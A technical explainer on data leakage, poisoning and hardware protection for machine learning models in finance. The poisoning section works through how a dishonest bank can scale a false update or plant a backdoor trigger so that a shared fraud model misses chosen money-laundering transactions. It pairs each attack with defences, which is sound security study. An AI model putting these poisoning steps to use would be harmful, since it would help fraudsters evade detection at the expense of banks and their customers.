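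Neural networks can also leak features during training. *Feature Reconstruction Attacks and Countermeasures of DNN training in Vertical Federated Learning* (2022) concludes that reconstruction is feasible unless the number of features is extremely large. A payment app that shares a handful of spending indicators is therefore more exposed to reconstruction than one that shares thousands, though data minimisation would normally favour sharing fewer.

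### Secure aggregation

The server needs only the sum of the updates to calculate the average. The secure aggregation protocol gives it this sum while hiding the individual updates. Each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One adds it to their update and the other subtracts it from theirs.

In this example, each of three banks sends one whole number, already weighted by its number of records. Banks A and B share a mask of 20, A and C share 7, and B and C share 11. The banks keep only the last two digits, like a counter that returns to 0 after 99, so −1 becomes 99 and −15 becomes 85.

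| Bank | True update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | + 20 + 7 | 32 |
| B | 8 | − 20 + 11 | 99 |
| C | 3 | − 7 − 11 | 85 |

The server adds 32, 99 and 85 to get 216, and the last two digits are 16. This is the sum of the true updates, 5 + 8 + 3, because every mask is added once and subtracted once. Real systems use a much larger range and a separate mask for every weight.

If bank C loses its connection before sending, its masks no longer cancel. A and B can then reveal the masks they shared with C so the server can remove them. But a dishonest server could receive C's number, pretend it never arrived, and use the revealed masks to turn 85 back into 3. Google's original protocol prevents this with an additional personal mask for each participant.

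Pairwise masks also require many more shared secrets in large groups. Ten banks need 45, but 1,000 participants need 499,500. Panth and Nigam reduce this to 9,500 by dividing participants into random groups of 20 in each round. However, each participant then depends on only 19 others. If all 19 conspire with the server, they can subtract their own masks and expose the remaining participant's update.

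The sum of the participants' updates is still visible. If two banks train together, each can subtract its own update from the total to get the other's. With more participants, the sum of their gradients looks like one participant's gradient on a larger batch. Summing updates from ten phones with 50 records each therefore gives about as much protection as using one batch of 500, and a dishonest server has recovered batches of that size completely. The recovered records would not automatically be linked to particular phones, but a detailed financial record may identify its owner anyway.

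A dishonest server can also send different models to different participants, an attack that Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese described in 2022. If the server gives everyone except bank A a model whose neurons never activate, the other participants' gradients are zero, and the sum reveals A's update even though the masks work correctly. Before they start training, participants can prevent this by comparing hashes of the models they received. That comparison would not reveal a harmful model sent to all of them.

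Hiding individual updates has another cost, as Sen and Dasgupta point out: the server can no longer inspect them for false ones.

### Differential privacy

In training, differential privacy takes two steps. The participant first clips each record's gradient, g, by shrinking it if its length exceeds a limit C:

ḡ = g / max(1, ‖g‖/C)

It then adds up the clipped gradients of L records, adds random noise, and divides by L:

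g̃ = (ḡ₁ + ḡ₂ + … + ḡ_L + noise) / L

The noise for each weight comes from a bell curve with standard deviation σC, where σ is a setting the participant chooses.

In the earlier example, the noise would protect the borrower, but clipping alone would not. The four numbers in the borrower's gradient, (1.26, 0.27, 0.6) and 0.3, have a combined length of 1.45. With C = 1, clipping divides them all by 1.45, so dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient still gives (4.2, 0.9, 2). With σ = 1, the typical noise is about five times as large as the clipped bias gradient of 0.21, so the division no longer recovers those values. In a batch of 1,000, the same noise changes the average gradient by only about 0.001, so the model can still learn.

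The strength of the guarantee depends on a number called ε. Adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a tiny allowance, δ. This factor is 7.4 for ε = 2 and nearly 3,000 for ε = 8. The guarantee usually covers one record rather than one customer, so a customer with 100 card payments in the data has much weaker protection than the stated ε suggests.

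Vero and colleagues tested noise against TabLeak on census data with batches of 32, without clipping and therefore without a formal guarantee:

| Noise (standard deviation) | Values recovered | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 84.6% |
| 0.001 | 75.4% | 84.5% |
| 0.01 | 58.0% | 84.4% |
| 0.1 | 41.3% | 84.1% |

Noise of 0.01 made the attack no better than guessing and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Smaller batches needed more noise. The loss could be much greater for fraud detection because frauds are so rare. The public card dataset that Panth and Nigam used contains 492 frauds in 284,807 transactions, so a model that never raises an alarm is 99.8% accurate. A useful model has to learn from those few hundred records, but differential privacy limits the influence of each record. A bank should therefore measure the loss in frauds caught at a fixed number of false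 alarms rather than in accuracy.

The protection also depends on who adds the noise. If the server adds it after collecting the updates, the finished model is protected, but the server's operator can still inspect the original updates. If each participant adds enough noise to protect its own update, the server receives little usable information about that participant, but the total noise is greater and reduces the model's accuracy more. As a compromise, each participant can add a small share of the noise while secure aggregation hides the individual updates. This works only if enough participants add their share. In vertical training, noise on the gradients does not stop a partner from calculating features from exact predictions later.

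### DPFinLLM, a private language model for finance

Attackers can reconstruct text as well as tables from gradients (*A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, 2026), so an assistant trained on customers' messages would need similar protection. In *When FinTech Meets Privacy*, Zhu, Leung and colleagues (2025) applied clipping and noise to DPFinLLM, their financial language model intended for use on devices. They started from two general models, Llama2 and ChatGLM2, and trained a small set of additional weights to classify financial news and tweets as positive, neutral or negative.

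The table compares the accuracy of each original model, its private version, and FinGPT, a financial model built on the same original without differential privacy.

| Dataset | Llama2: original / private / FinGPT | ChatGLM2: original / private / FinGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 47% / 80% / 87% | 45% / 47% / 85% |
| Headlines and microblogs | 79% / 81% / 75% | 84% / 84% / 83% |
| Finance tweets | 38% / 73% / 89% | 33% / 72% / 88% |
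| News labelled by a language model | 57% / 57% / 63% | 56% / 56% / 64% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that DPFinLLM performs comparably to fully trained models. This is fair for the headlines, where the original models were already good. The private Llama2 version improved a lot on news and tweets but still trailed FinGPT by 7 points on news and 16 on tweets. The private ChatGLM2 version improved substantially only on tweets. FinGPT's training also differed in other ways, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of the privacy protection.

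The privacy guarantees vary across the results. Both private versions that reached 80% or more with Llama2 used ε = 8, and other entries used values from 2 to 8. In some tests, weaker privacy even lowered the scores, probably more because the training was unstable than because of the privacy level.

The experiments leave a bank's main questions open. Zhu and colleagues trained on news and tweets rather than customer records, and they did not attack the model to see what it revealed. The training was not federated, so the noise protected the data from users of the finished model but not from whoever trained it. The original models have 6 and 7 billion weights, which is large for a phone, and the team did not measure speed or memory use on one.

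### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with numbers it cannot read. In the Paillier scheme, multiplying two encrypted numbers produces the encrypted sum of the originals. Banks can therefore encrypt their updates, let the server combine them, and decrypt only the total. This method gives the same basic protection as masks, without the problem of masks failing to cancel when a bank disconnects.

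Paillier encryption is slow because each bank has to perform a computationally intensive operation on 2,048-bit numbers for every weight. Panth and Nigam estimate that their masking system would be about 34 times faster with 1,000 participants, but they extrapolated this from smaller tests.

Encryption also requires trusting whoever holds the decryption key. A server that obtains the key can read every update, and the decrypted total leaks as much as any other sum of updates. Encrypted exchanges can also leak data in vertical training. *Vertical Federated Learning* (2022), a survey, describes an attack on logistic regression in which one partner collects values that a coordinator has decrypted for it. The partner then uses them to set up equations and solve for the other partner's features.

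### What financial trials have tested

Published trials mostly measure whether joint training catches more crime. Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks, reported in September 2025 that in experiments with 13 financial institutions, a jointly trained model was twice as effective at finding known frauds as a model trained at one institution. The test used ten million artificial transactions, so no real customer data could leak, and the result does not measure how well the training updates would protect such data.

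Panth and Nigam report a similar benefit in a simulation that divided the card dataset among ten imaginary banks. The joint model caught 91.2% of the frauds, compared with an average of 68% for the models the banks trained alone. These figures do not include false alarms, and ten random portions of one dataset resemble each other far more than data from ten real banks would.

Project Aurora, a 2023 study by the innovation hub of the Bank for International Settlements, used artificial data to compare ways of detecting money laundering within one bank, across a country and across borders. It found that looking beyond a single bank helped. Its main results concern detection rather than resistance to an attacker.

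The UK-US privacy prize came closer to a security test because, in its last phase, independent teams tried to break the finalists' privacy protections. The two governments offered $1.6 million for privacy-preserving systems, with one track on financial crime and another on predicting infections. In the financial track, an artificial version of Swift held the payment messages and artificial banks held the account details, so the data was split by column as well as by customer. The teams' attacks provide better evidence than a design document, but they cover only the methods those teams knew in early 2023, more than three years before the single-round attack on whole batches.

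A bank that joins such a project can test its own update before sending it, without waiting for the next competition. It can run the published attacks on the update and check the results against its own records to count how many customers' data the attacks recovered.

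## Poisoning a model trained by many participants

Poisoning means corrupting a model by feeding false data or false updates into its training. The masks and noise that protect participants' data from the server in federated learning don't protect the shared model from a dishonest participant. The server never receives the records behind an update, so it is hard to check whether the update came from honest training. The attacker could be a customer whose phone takes part, a merchant who supplies payment records, or a bank. An intruder or a bribed employee could also poison the model from inside an honest bank.

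### False labels, false updates and backdoors

Labels are the easiest thing for a participant to falsify. A label is the answer attached to a training record, such as "fraud" or "legitimate". A phone's owner could mark scam messages as harmless, a merchant could report disputed payments as settled, and a lender could relabel defaulted loans as repaid. Each could then run the training software exactly as agreed.

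A participant who controls the software can skip the training and send any update they like. False updates can do more damage than false records, because training on false records can't produce every update an attacker might want. But false updates are harder to send from other people's phones, since the attacker has to break into the app or the operating system instead of just feeding the app false records.

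Some attackers want to make the model worse for everybody, perhaps to harm a competitor. A fraudster gains more from a model that works normally except on one kind of fraud. According to *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, a dishonest bank could make a shared model miss chosen types of transaction, opening a "safe passage" for money laundering. False updates to a shared credit model could get chosen kinds of applicant approved. Overall accuracy would hardly change, so an average test score wouldn't reveal the attack.

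A backdoor is an even narrower attack. For example, a fraudster might train the model to approve any transfer with a certain combination of amount, time and payment reference. A backdoor planted during training reaches every participant in the next official version, whereas someone who adds one to a finished model file has to get that file onto each victim's phone.

Most research on backdoors uses images, and *CatBack* (2025) found only a few studies of tabular data. In one federated experiment it describes, the attackers built their trigger from the six features that mattered least to the model. A later study of more datasets found that triggers built from the most important features worked slightly better. The study mainly used trigger values within the normal range, because a defender can easily spot values outside it.

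### How one bank can outweigh nine

Suppose ten banks train a fraud model and the server gives them equal weight. In each round it adds the average of their changes to the current weights:

new w = w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₁₀) / 10

If ten banks train a model by averaging the changes they each send, an attacker among them who wants the model to change by d sends 10 · d. Averaging divides this by ten, so the model changes by d plus a tenth of the sum of the other banks' changes. Late in training, the honest banks' changes are small because the model already fits their data, so the attacker gets almost exactly the change they wanted.

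In the simple fraud model described earlier, the newness of the recipient's account had a weight of 2. Nine honest banks want to raise this weight slightly, by 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.05. The tenth bank launders money through new accounts and wants the weight to be zero, a change of −2. If it sends −2, the average is −0.173 and the weight only falls to about 1.83. If it sends −20, the average is:

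(0.27 − 20) / 10 = −1.973

The weight falls to 0.027, so an account's newness has almost no effect on the model's output. To make the weight exactly zero, the attacker would have to send −20.27, which requires knowing the other banks' total.

Wingarz, Lauscher and colleagues report in *SoK: Towards Security and Safety of Edge AI* that a single participant can poison a model in one round, but that the model slowly recovers once the attack stops. An attacker would therefore prefer to strike near the end of training or to keep attacking.

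If the server gives more influence to banks with more records, the attacker can also overstate its number of records. Suppose nine honest banks have 10,000 records each and the attacker claims 810,000. The attacker gets 90% of the total weight without enlarging its update.

The simplest defence is for the server to shrink any update that exceeds a size limit before averaging all the updates. With a limit of 0.05, the attacker's −20 becomes −0.05 and the average is 0.022, compared with 0.03 for the honest banks alone, so the attacker slows the change but does not reverse it.

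However, a real update contains many weights, and the limit usually applies to their combined length. Suppose the model has 10,000 weights and an honest bank changes each by about 0.03. Its update has length 0.03 · √10,000 = 3, so the limit has to be at least 3. The attacker can leave 9,999 weights unchanged and send −3 for the one that matters. The average change to that weight is then −0.273, and eight such rounds would take the weight from 2 to below zero if the honest changes stayed the same. A separate limit for each weight would prevent this.

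### Median, trimmed mean and distance

Other rules are meant to keep outliers out of the result. The median of the ten values is the midpoint between the fifth and sixth in sorted order, which here is 0.03. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Dropping one from each end removes −20 and 0.05 and gives 0.0275.

Krum compares whole updates instead of treating each weight separately. It scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its nearest neighbours, and adopts the update with the lowest score. With ten participants and one suspected attacker, it uses the seven nearest neighbours. A bank's update of 0.03 scores 0.0008 and the attacker's update scores about 2,800, so Krum adopts 0.03. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several updates with good scores.

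The table adds two harder cases. In one, a second attacker who also sends −20 replaces the bank that sent 0.05. In the other, that bank is honest but sends 0.50, because a gang has started using new accounts to defraud its customers.

| Rule | One attacker | Two attackers | One attacker, one unusual honest bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest banks alone | 0.030 | 0.0275 | 0.080 |
| Plain average | −1.973 | −3.978 | −1.928 |
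| Average with a limit of 0.05 | 0.022 | 0.012 | 0.022 |
| Median | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.030 |
| Trimmed mean, one from each end | 0.0275 | −2.478 | 0.0275 |
| Krum | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

The trimmed mean fails with two attackers because it drops only one of their values. The server has to guess the number of attackers in advance, and a cautious guess makes it discard more of the honest values.

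In the last column, the unusual bank has discovered a new kind of fraud, but all four protective rules give the same result as if it had sent an ordinary 0.05. They treat its warning much as they treat the attack, and a better guess would not solve this problem. Sen and Dasgupta make the general point that a server that cannot see local data struggles to tell honest differences from manipulation.

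### Different customers and rare frauds

Honest participants in finance will normally send quite different updates if, for example, one is a bank for small businesses, another a student payment app and another a mortgage lender. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared the accuracy of several rules for combining updates, using images divided unevenly among 1,000 participants. Plain averaging, a size limit and the trimmed mean all reached 86.6%, Multi-Krum 86.2% and the median 84.2%. Krum reached only 46.9% because it uses one participant's update and ignores everyone else's data.

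Overall accuracy may also stay high while the model gets worse at detecting rare cases. Dividing the public card dataset's 492 frauds among ten banks would give each bank about 49, and a particular kind of fraud might appear only three times at each. A dishonest bank could invent 300 payments of that kind and label them legitimate. Its update would then contain a strong false signal about this fraud, with only faint signals in the honest banks' updates to counter it.

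False labels are also difficult to filter out. *AntiFLipper* (2025) notes that they can produce updates of ordinary size, which a size limit would leave unchanged. *Secure and Private Federated Learning* (2025) tested Krum and its variants on tweets labelled by sentiment. These methods coped with some other attacks but struggled when attackers swapped the labels, because the false updates moved the model in a wrong but plausible direction. *AntiFLipper* proposes a way to detect such attackers, but it is less effective when they falsify their reports and participants hold very different mixtures of labels. The mixture of labels in fraud data could easily vary this much between different kinds of institution.

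### Experiments on fraud detection

Published tests of poisoning on real financial data are scarce. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (Nayak, 2024) simulated 20 institutions training a model together on a task resembling fraud detection. Five of the institutions reversed and doubled their updates. The table gives the results after 60 rounds. The F1 scores are for the rarer class, which stands in for fraud.

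| Method | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | 84.1% | 0.722 |
| Plain average, attacked | 67.7% | 0.030 |
| Plain average with privacy noise, attacked | 66.3% | 0.024 |
| Trimmed mean, attacked | 76.7% | 0.393 |
| Trimmed mean with privacy noise, attacked | 65.1% | 0.119 |

An accuracy of 67.7% is worse than the roughly 70% that a model would have scored by never reporting fraud. The trimmed mean recovered about half of the lost F1. For each weight, it dropped the highest 30% and lowest 30% of values, so only eight of the 20 institutions influenced the result.

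The noise then undid most of that recovery, because it spread out the honest updates and made the false ones harder to distinguish. The noise may also have provided less privacy than the paper suggests. Nayak's approximate formula gives an ε of about 9, but assumes that each institution takes part in one round out of 20 on average. All of them took part in every round, which weakens the guarantee considerably.

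The test is useful for comparing the rules, but not for estimating the danger to a real bank. The data was artificial, about 30% of the records belonged to the rarer class, and a quarter of the institutions were attackers. When Nayak varied the share of attackers, plain averaging stayed close to its normal accuracy until the share reached about 20%. The attack also aimed at general damage, whereas a laundering gang would want a much smaller change.

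### Poisoning from outside the group

A fraudster can poison a bank's data without joining the training. *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) studied a model that one bank trains on its own payments. If the bank misses a fraud, the payment enters the training data as legitimate. The next version of the model is less likely to flag similar payments, and the fraudster can gradually steal larger amounts.

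The bank, not the fraudster, assigns the labels. The fraudster instead tests possible frauds on an imitation of the bank's model and submits those that pass, much as they could with a copy taken from an app.

Paladini and colleagues added artificial frauds to two real banking datasets and simulated attacks on 30 customers. An attacker who knew everything about the bank's system went unnoticed and stole up to a million euros. When the attacker had partial or no knowledge, the bank detected the attack 55% to 91% of the time, but many attacks still lasted long enough, up to a couple of months, to steal €41,995 to €388,342 on average. In practice, quick reporting by customers helps defend against these attacks, because a complaint could correct a false label before the bank retrains its model.

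One countermeasure is for the bank to alter legitimate payments to resemble stealthy frauds, label them as fraud and train on them. In tests against attackers with limited knowledge, this sometimes stopped every fraud and otherwise reduced the average amount stolen by 32% to 96%. Against attackers with full knowledge, the reduction was 18% to 84%. One type of model improved less and sometimes got worse. False alarms rose by 13% to 83% depending on the model, which could be expensive for a bank that checks alarms by hand.

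The experiment did not use federated learning, but a bank whose data had been poisoned this way would pass on the damage if it helped train a shared model. The bank would be an honest participant that believed its update was correct.

### How many attackers are realistic

Many papers on poisoning assume that attackers control 20% to 50% of the participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic. For a keyboard app with a billion installations, controlling 25% of participants would mean hacking 250 million phones. Phones cost about $25 each to buy, and a large network of hacked ones needs constant maintenance to escape detection. An attacker with that much access could steal the owners' bank logins instead of poisoning the model.

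They propose realistic upper limits of about 0.1% of participants for false data and 0.01% for false updates, which require deeper access to the device. The table gives the model's accuracy at those shares under plain averaging.

| Data | No attack | False data, 0.1% | False updates, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Everyday photos | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
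| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Elsewhere in the paper, the losses for the handwriting data are different, at about 5 points for false data and 2 for false updates. The smallest shares are also hard to interpret, because the test on shopping records had 5,000 participants, and 0.01% of them is half a participant.

With a limit on update size, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, no attack at these shares lowered accuracy by more than about one percentage point. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that shared training is highly robust in practice with simple defences. One reason is that the server selects only a few phones in each round, so most rounds include no attacker.

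The conclusion holds only if someone switches the defences on. A loss of nine points on shopping records is large enough to matter. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, found no listed protection against poisoning in seven of nine industry platforms. One of the seven is FATE, from the Chinese online bank WeBank.

*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) disputes the claim that existing defences are enough. It reports that earlier attacks often pushed a weight up in one round and down in the next, so much of the damage cancelled out. In the paper's own attack, the attacker picks a random direction for each weight and keeps to it in every round. If the shared model stops moving in the chosen directions, the attacker infers that a defence is removing the updates and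 sends smaller ones. In the ten-bank example, an update of −0.05 contributes only −0.005 per round, but over 100 rounds that adds up to −0.5 unless the honest banks' data pulls the weight back.

Xie and colleagues tested the attack on five datasets, with plain averaging and eight defences. The attack raised the error rate by 16 to 91 percentage points, and in 29 of 45 cases the model did about as badly as random guessing or worse. The attackers needed no real data, but they added one fake participant for every five genuine ones (240 alongside 1,200), which is far more than Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic.

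This dispute depends largely on how easily an attacker can create fake participants. Xie and colleagues argue that one laptop can imitate many phones, while Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the service already keeps out fake accounts. A payment app can do this more easily than a keyboard app because it normally verifies its customers' identities. An attacker would need 200,000 false identities to make up a fifth of one million users, but only 240 in a trial with 1,200 phones. The number of fake accounts is not the only thing to watch, because another attack, *BadSampler* (2024), was built to work within the limits that Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed.

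Percentages are less helpful when the participants are banks, because one dishonest bank in a group of ten is 10% of the group, and all ten usually take part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues instead argue that false updates from banks are impractical because banks sign contracts and maintain their systems professionally, and an intruder would have to stay inside those systems for a long time. They therefore tested only false data, which had no effect on overall accuracy in a group of 50 institutions.

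That makes deliberate sabotage by a bank unlikely, but it is less reassuring about fraud. A criminal group with an accomplice inside one bank has a strong financial motive, and a fraudster who poisons a bank's records from outside doesn't need an accomplice. More importantly, the tests measured general damage, and Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that simple false labels can plant a backdoor despite the best defences of the time.

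Chen and colleagues tested backdoors under more realistic conditions. They used 100 participants, of whom 1% to 10% were dishonest, and selected ten at random per round. On hospital records, one attack worked consistently while three others had much less success. On shopping records, one attack succeeded briefly but also ruined the model's ordinary accuracy, which would have revealed the attack. Several attacks on images and text remained effective. These tests used plain averaging without a defence. The random selection weakened the attackers, but a group of banks would not use it.

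### Checking updates that the server cannot read

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all require the server to compare individual updates, but secure aggregation hides those updates to protect customers' records. If the server sees only the total, a single poisoned update of −20 can go unnoticed until the model starts missing fraud.

One compromise is to reveal totals for small groups. Suppose the ten banks form five pairs. Four pairs add up to roughly 0.06 each and the attacker's pair to about −19.97, so the server discards that pair, including the honest bank in it. Larger groups hide each participant better, but each discard then removes more honest participants. With groups of 20, the size Panth and Nigam use for their masks, the server would discard 19 honest participants along with a lone attacker. Fifty attackers, one in each of 50 groups, could spoil the updates of all 1,000 participants.

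Cryptographic proofs avoid discarding honest participants. Each bank first sends a commitment, which fixes its numbers without revealing them, and then a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed numbers lie within agreed limits without revealing anything else about them. The server must also check that the masked update contains the same numbers. With a limit of 0.05 per weight, the dishonest bank could no longer send −20, and the total would be as safe as it is with an ordinary size limit.

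A limit on updates would still let through a bank that sends −0.05 in every round, or one that trained on false labels. The limit also has to suit participants whose updates nobody can see, and a strict limit would again suppress updates from the bank with the unusual fraud. Even a proof that a bank had calculated its update correctly from a fixed set of records would not show that the records were true.

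Proofs also take computing power, because they must cover every weight in every round. Ten banks could probably handle this for a small fraud model, but it would be a heavier burden on phones. The designs can also have flaws. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reports vulnerabilities in a scheme that was meant to both keep updates private and stop poisoning.

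Banks can also test the shared model without seeing any participant's update. Chen and colleagues recommend watching for unexplained losses of accuracy and for unusual swings between rounds. For fraud detection, each bank could run every new version on its own recent cases, count how many it catches of each kind of fraud, and reject a version that suddenly misses one kind. This should expose the laundering bank's attack in the example, provided another bank has seen fraud through new accounts. It would probably not expose a backdoor, because the honest banks' records are unlikely to contain the trigger.

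## Running models inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) lets a phone decrypt a model in memory that even the operating system cannot read. TEEs have long handled small jobs such as guarding cryptographic keys. Models are much larger than keys, and most research on shielding models in TEEs deals with this difference in size.

### From the key to the result

The most common TEE on edge devices is TrustZone, from the chip designer Arm. It gives the processor an ordinary state for the phone's usual operating system and apps, and a secure state for a small second operating system and a few programs called trusted applications. The hardware blocks software in the ordinary state from accessing protected memory.

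A bank could run a whole face check in the TEE roughly as follows. The steps adapt a design from *DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020).

1. The bank ships the encrypted model with its app. The phone proves to the bank's server that its TEE is running approved software, and the server sends the decryption key over a connection that ends inside the TEE.
2. The TEE puts the key in its own secure storage.
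3. When the customer starts the check, the banking app reads the encrypted model and passes it to the trusted application through a shared buffer.
4. The trusted application copies the model into secure memory and decrypts it there.
5. The app puts the selfie in the buffer. The trusted application runs the model on it and keeps all intermediate values in secure memory.
6. The trusted application puts only the result, such as a score, in the buffer for the app to read.

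The operating system can see the encrypted file, the selfie, the score and how long the calculation took, but not the key, the weights or the intermediate values. It can also supply a false selfie, change the score or refuse to start the check. A phone maker could put the camera under the TEE's control, but a bank can't do that from its app.

The phone's owner can still build an imitation of the model from its answers to queries, although a trusted application could cap the number of queries. But installing a trusted application on customers' phones normally requires the phone maker's cooperation, and Huang and colleagues conclude that phones still lack widely adopted software for running models in TEEs.

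### Little memory and no accelerator

Mo and colleagues tested their design on a development board comparable to a phone. The board had 16 mebibytes (MiB) of secure memory, and the trusted application could use 14 MiB of it. Alipay's 1.91-megabyte language model would probably fit, but several of the image models Mo and colleagues tested, at 66 to 159 megabytes, would not. On a smaller board with 5 MiB, the last layer of a model with 1,000 possible answers used 4 MiB alone. The cheapest devices have far less. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) reports that small controller chips have tens of kilobytes of secure memory, which is generally too little for a whole model.

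A phone maker could reserve more memory for the trusted execution environment (TEE), but TrustZone protects only a few unbroken blocks. Phones usually set these blocks aside at startup, and ordinary apps can't use them even when the TEE is idle.

Models also run more slowly inside the TEE because it has to use the main processor. The graphics chip and AI accelerator normally belong to the ordinary side, where camera and photo apps need them. In *TEESlice*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on a desktop computer with SGX, Intel's TEE. Five image models processed 1.3 to 7.7 images per second inside the TEE and 84 to 495 on an unprotected graphics chip. The slower speed could be enough for checking a few still photos, but not for a check that guides the customer through live video.

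### Protecting only some layers

If the whole model doesn't fit in the TEE, a developer can put the most sensitive part there and run the rest outside. DarkneTZ protects the last layers. Early layers of an image model tend to learn general things such as colours, while later layers learn details specific to the training data, so membership inference should depend mostly on the later layers.

The first results supported this. When one model trained on everyday photos had no protection, 85% of the records that the attack labelled as training data were in fact training data. Putting only the output layer in the TEE reduced this to 51%, about the same as guessing. However, the models had memorised a great deal of their training data. This one was 97% accurate on its training photos and 44% on new ones, which made it an unusually easy target.

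Hiding the last layer added about 3% to processor time. Mo and colleagues also report a 10% increase from filling the secure memory with as many layers as possible, but that figure applies to training. For a single inference, filling the memory increased processor time up to tenfold, mostly because the phone had to start the trusted application and reserve memory for it. Later inferences didn't need this setup, so a banking app could avoid most of the delay by starting the trusted application before the customer reaches the check.

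### How a public model helps the attacker

Companies usually build an image model by downloading a public one and continuing to train it on their own data. Li and colleagues showed that this practice undermines the split between protected and exposed layers. The attacker identifies which public model the company started from, downloads it, and replaces its layers with the corresponding ones exposed on the phone. The remaining public layers are already a good approximation of the protected ones. The attacker then trains the combined model on answers from the original, using fewer than 1% as many answers as there were training records.

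The table shows how accurate the attacker's copy was for one type of model on two sets of photos. The last column shows the average accuracy across 20 combinations of model and data, relative to a model entirely inside the TEE.

| What the TEE protects | Everyday photos | Face photos | Average, relative to full protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.9% | 90.8% | 4.57 |
| Last layer (DarkneTZ) | 87.6% | 85.7% | 4.27 |
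| First four layers | 93.9% | 84.7% | 4.10 |
| Largest 1% of weights | 89.9% | 65.0% | 3.85 |
| Random 20% of layers | 92.6% | 76.4% | 4.20 |
| Simple steps between layers, with other weights disguised (ShadowNet) | 91.6% | 89.4% | 4.56 |
| Private parts separated before training (TEESlice) | 31.4% | 52.0% | 1.32 |
| Whole model | 19.9% | 45.4% | 1.00 |

Protecting the last layer lowered the attacker's score by only 5 to 8 percentage points in these two tests. It also protected the training data less well than Mo and colleagues had found. In one test, membership inference was still 81% accurate against DarkneTZ, compared with 83% against an unprotected model.

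Putting more layers in the TEE improves security, but how many were needed varied with the model and the data. To get close to the security of full protection, the earlier designs had to run an average of 46% to 97% of the computation in the TEE, which removes most of the benefit of splitting the model.

### Separating the private part before training

TEESlice divides the model before training it on private data. The earlier designs divided it after training, when the private data had already influenced weights throughout the model. In TEESlice, the public model stays unchanged and runs outside the TEE, since it contains nothing secret. The developer adds small private pieces, called slices, trains only those on the company's data, and removes the ones that contribute least. The remaining slices run in the TEE.

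The two parts have to exchange values during the calculation, and an attacker who saw those values could use them to reconstruct the slices. The TEE therefore adds a secret random number, called a pad, to each value it sends out. For example, if the value is 5, the pad is 40, and the public layer multiplies by 3, the graphics chip receives 45 and returns 135. The TEE has already calculated that the pad contributes 3 · 40 = 120, so it subtracts this and gets 15, the same as 3 · 5. The real system uses remainders after division by a large prime number, so that the size of the padded value reveals nothing about the original.

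On average, only 3.4% of the calculation had to run in the TEE. The desktop processed 40 to 86 images per second, and the model lost about 0.3% of its accuracy. The slices and their working data needed 32 to 64 megabytes of secure memory, which fit within the roughly 93 megabytes available in SGX but was at least twice what Mo and colleagues had on their board. A phone version would need smaller slices or more secure memory.

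Li and colleagues say TEESlice is as secure as full protection. But in 15 of the 20 tests, the attacker's copy was more accurate than a copy of a fully protected model, by up to 16 percentage points. They found no statistically significant difference when they gave the attacker more answers to train on. TEESlice is much better than the earlier splits, but a developer has to choose it before training.

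### Checking a calculation without hiding the model

The pads come from *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018), an earlier system for cloud servers. Its TEE passes the heavy multiplications to a fast but untrusted graphics chip, then checks the answers with little computation.

Suppose a layer multiplies the input x = (2, 3) by a table of weights W with rows (1, 4) and (2, 5). The correct output is y = (8, 23). Beforehand, the TEE picks secret random numbers, s = (3, 7), and calculates Ws = (31, 41). When the graphics chip returns y, the TEE compares two sums:

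y · s = 8 · 3 + 23 · 7 = 185

x · (Ws) = 2 · 31 + 3 · 41 = 185

If the chip had returned (9, 23), the first sum would have been 188 and the TEE would have detected the error. A false answer could pass by luck, but this is very unlikely when the secret numbers come from a large range. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the check takes about 2,000 multiplications instead of a million.

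Slalom was 6 to 20 times faster than running the whole model in the trusted execution environment (TEE), or 4 to 11 times faster when it also used pads to hide the inputs. It does not hide the model's weights, because the graphics chip needs them to do the multiplication. This was acceptable on a cloud server whose operator already owned the model, but on a customer's phone, the customer could read the weights.

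The difference matters to a bank because correct execution and confidentiality are separate goals. A Slalom-style check could stop a fraudster from altering a layer's output during a face check, but not from copying the model. Hiding the weights without checking the calculations done outside the protected hardware would prevent copying but not tampering. TEESlice combines pads with Slalom's check, and the weights it keeps outside the protected hardware can stay readable because they are already public.

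### Compressed models and disguised weights

Earlier methods of disguising weights could not handle the 8-bit whole numbers common in phone models. TSQP, a 2025 system by Huang and colleagues, is designed for these models. Each group of whole numbers has a scale, a multiplier that converts them back to real values, so a stored 50 with a scale of 0.02 represents 1.0. TSQP keeps important scales in the TEE and leaves the 8-bit arithmetic outside, where an attacker can see the 50 but not what it represents. It also trains the weights to be less similar to those of public models and checks whether the outside calculations are correct.

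This design needs little secure memory for weights because each scale serves many of them. Researchers disagree about whether it hides enough. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *TZ-LLM* that attackers with a public base model can still defeat designs that disguise weights and leave them outside secure memory.

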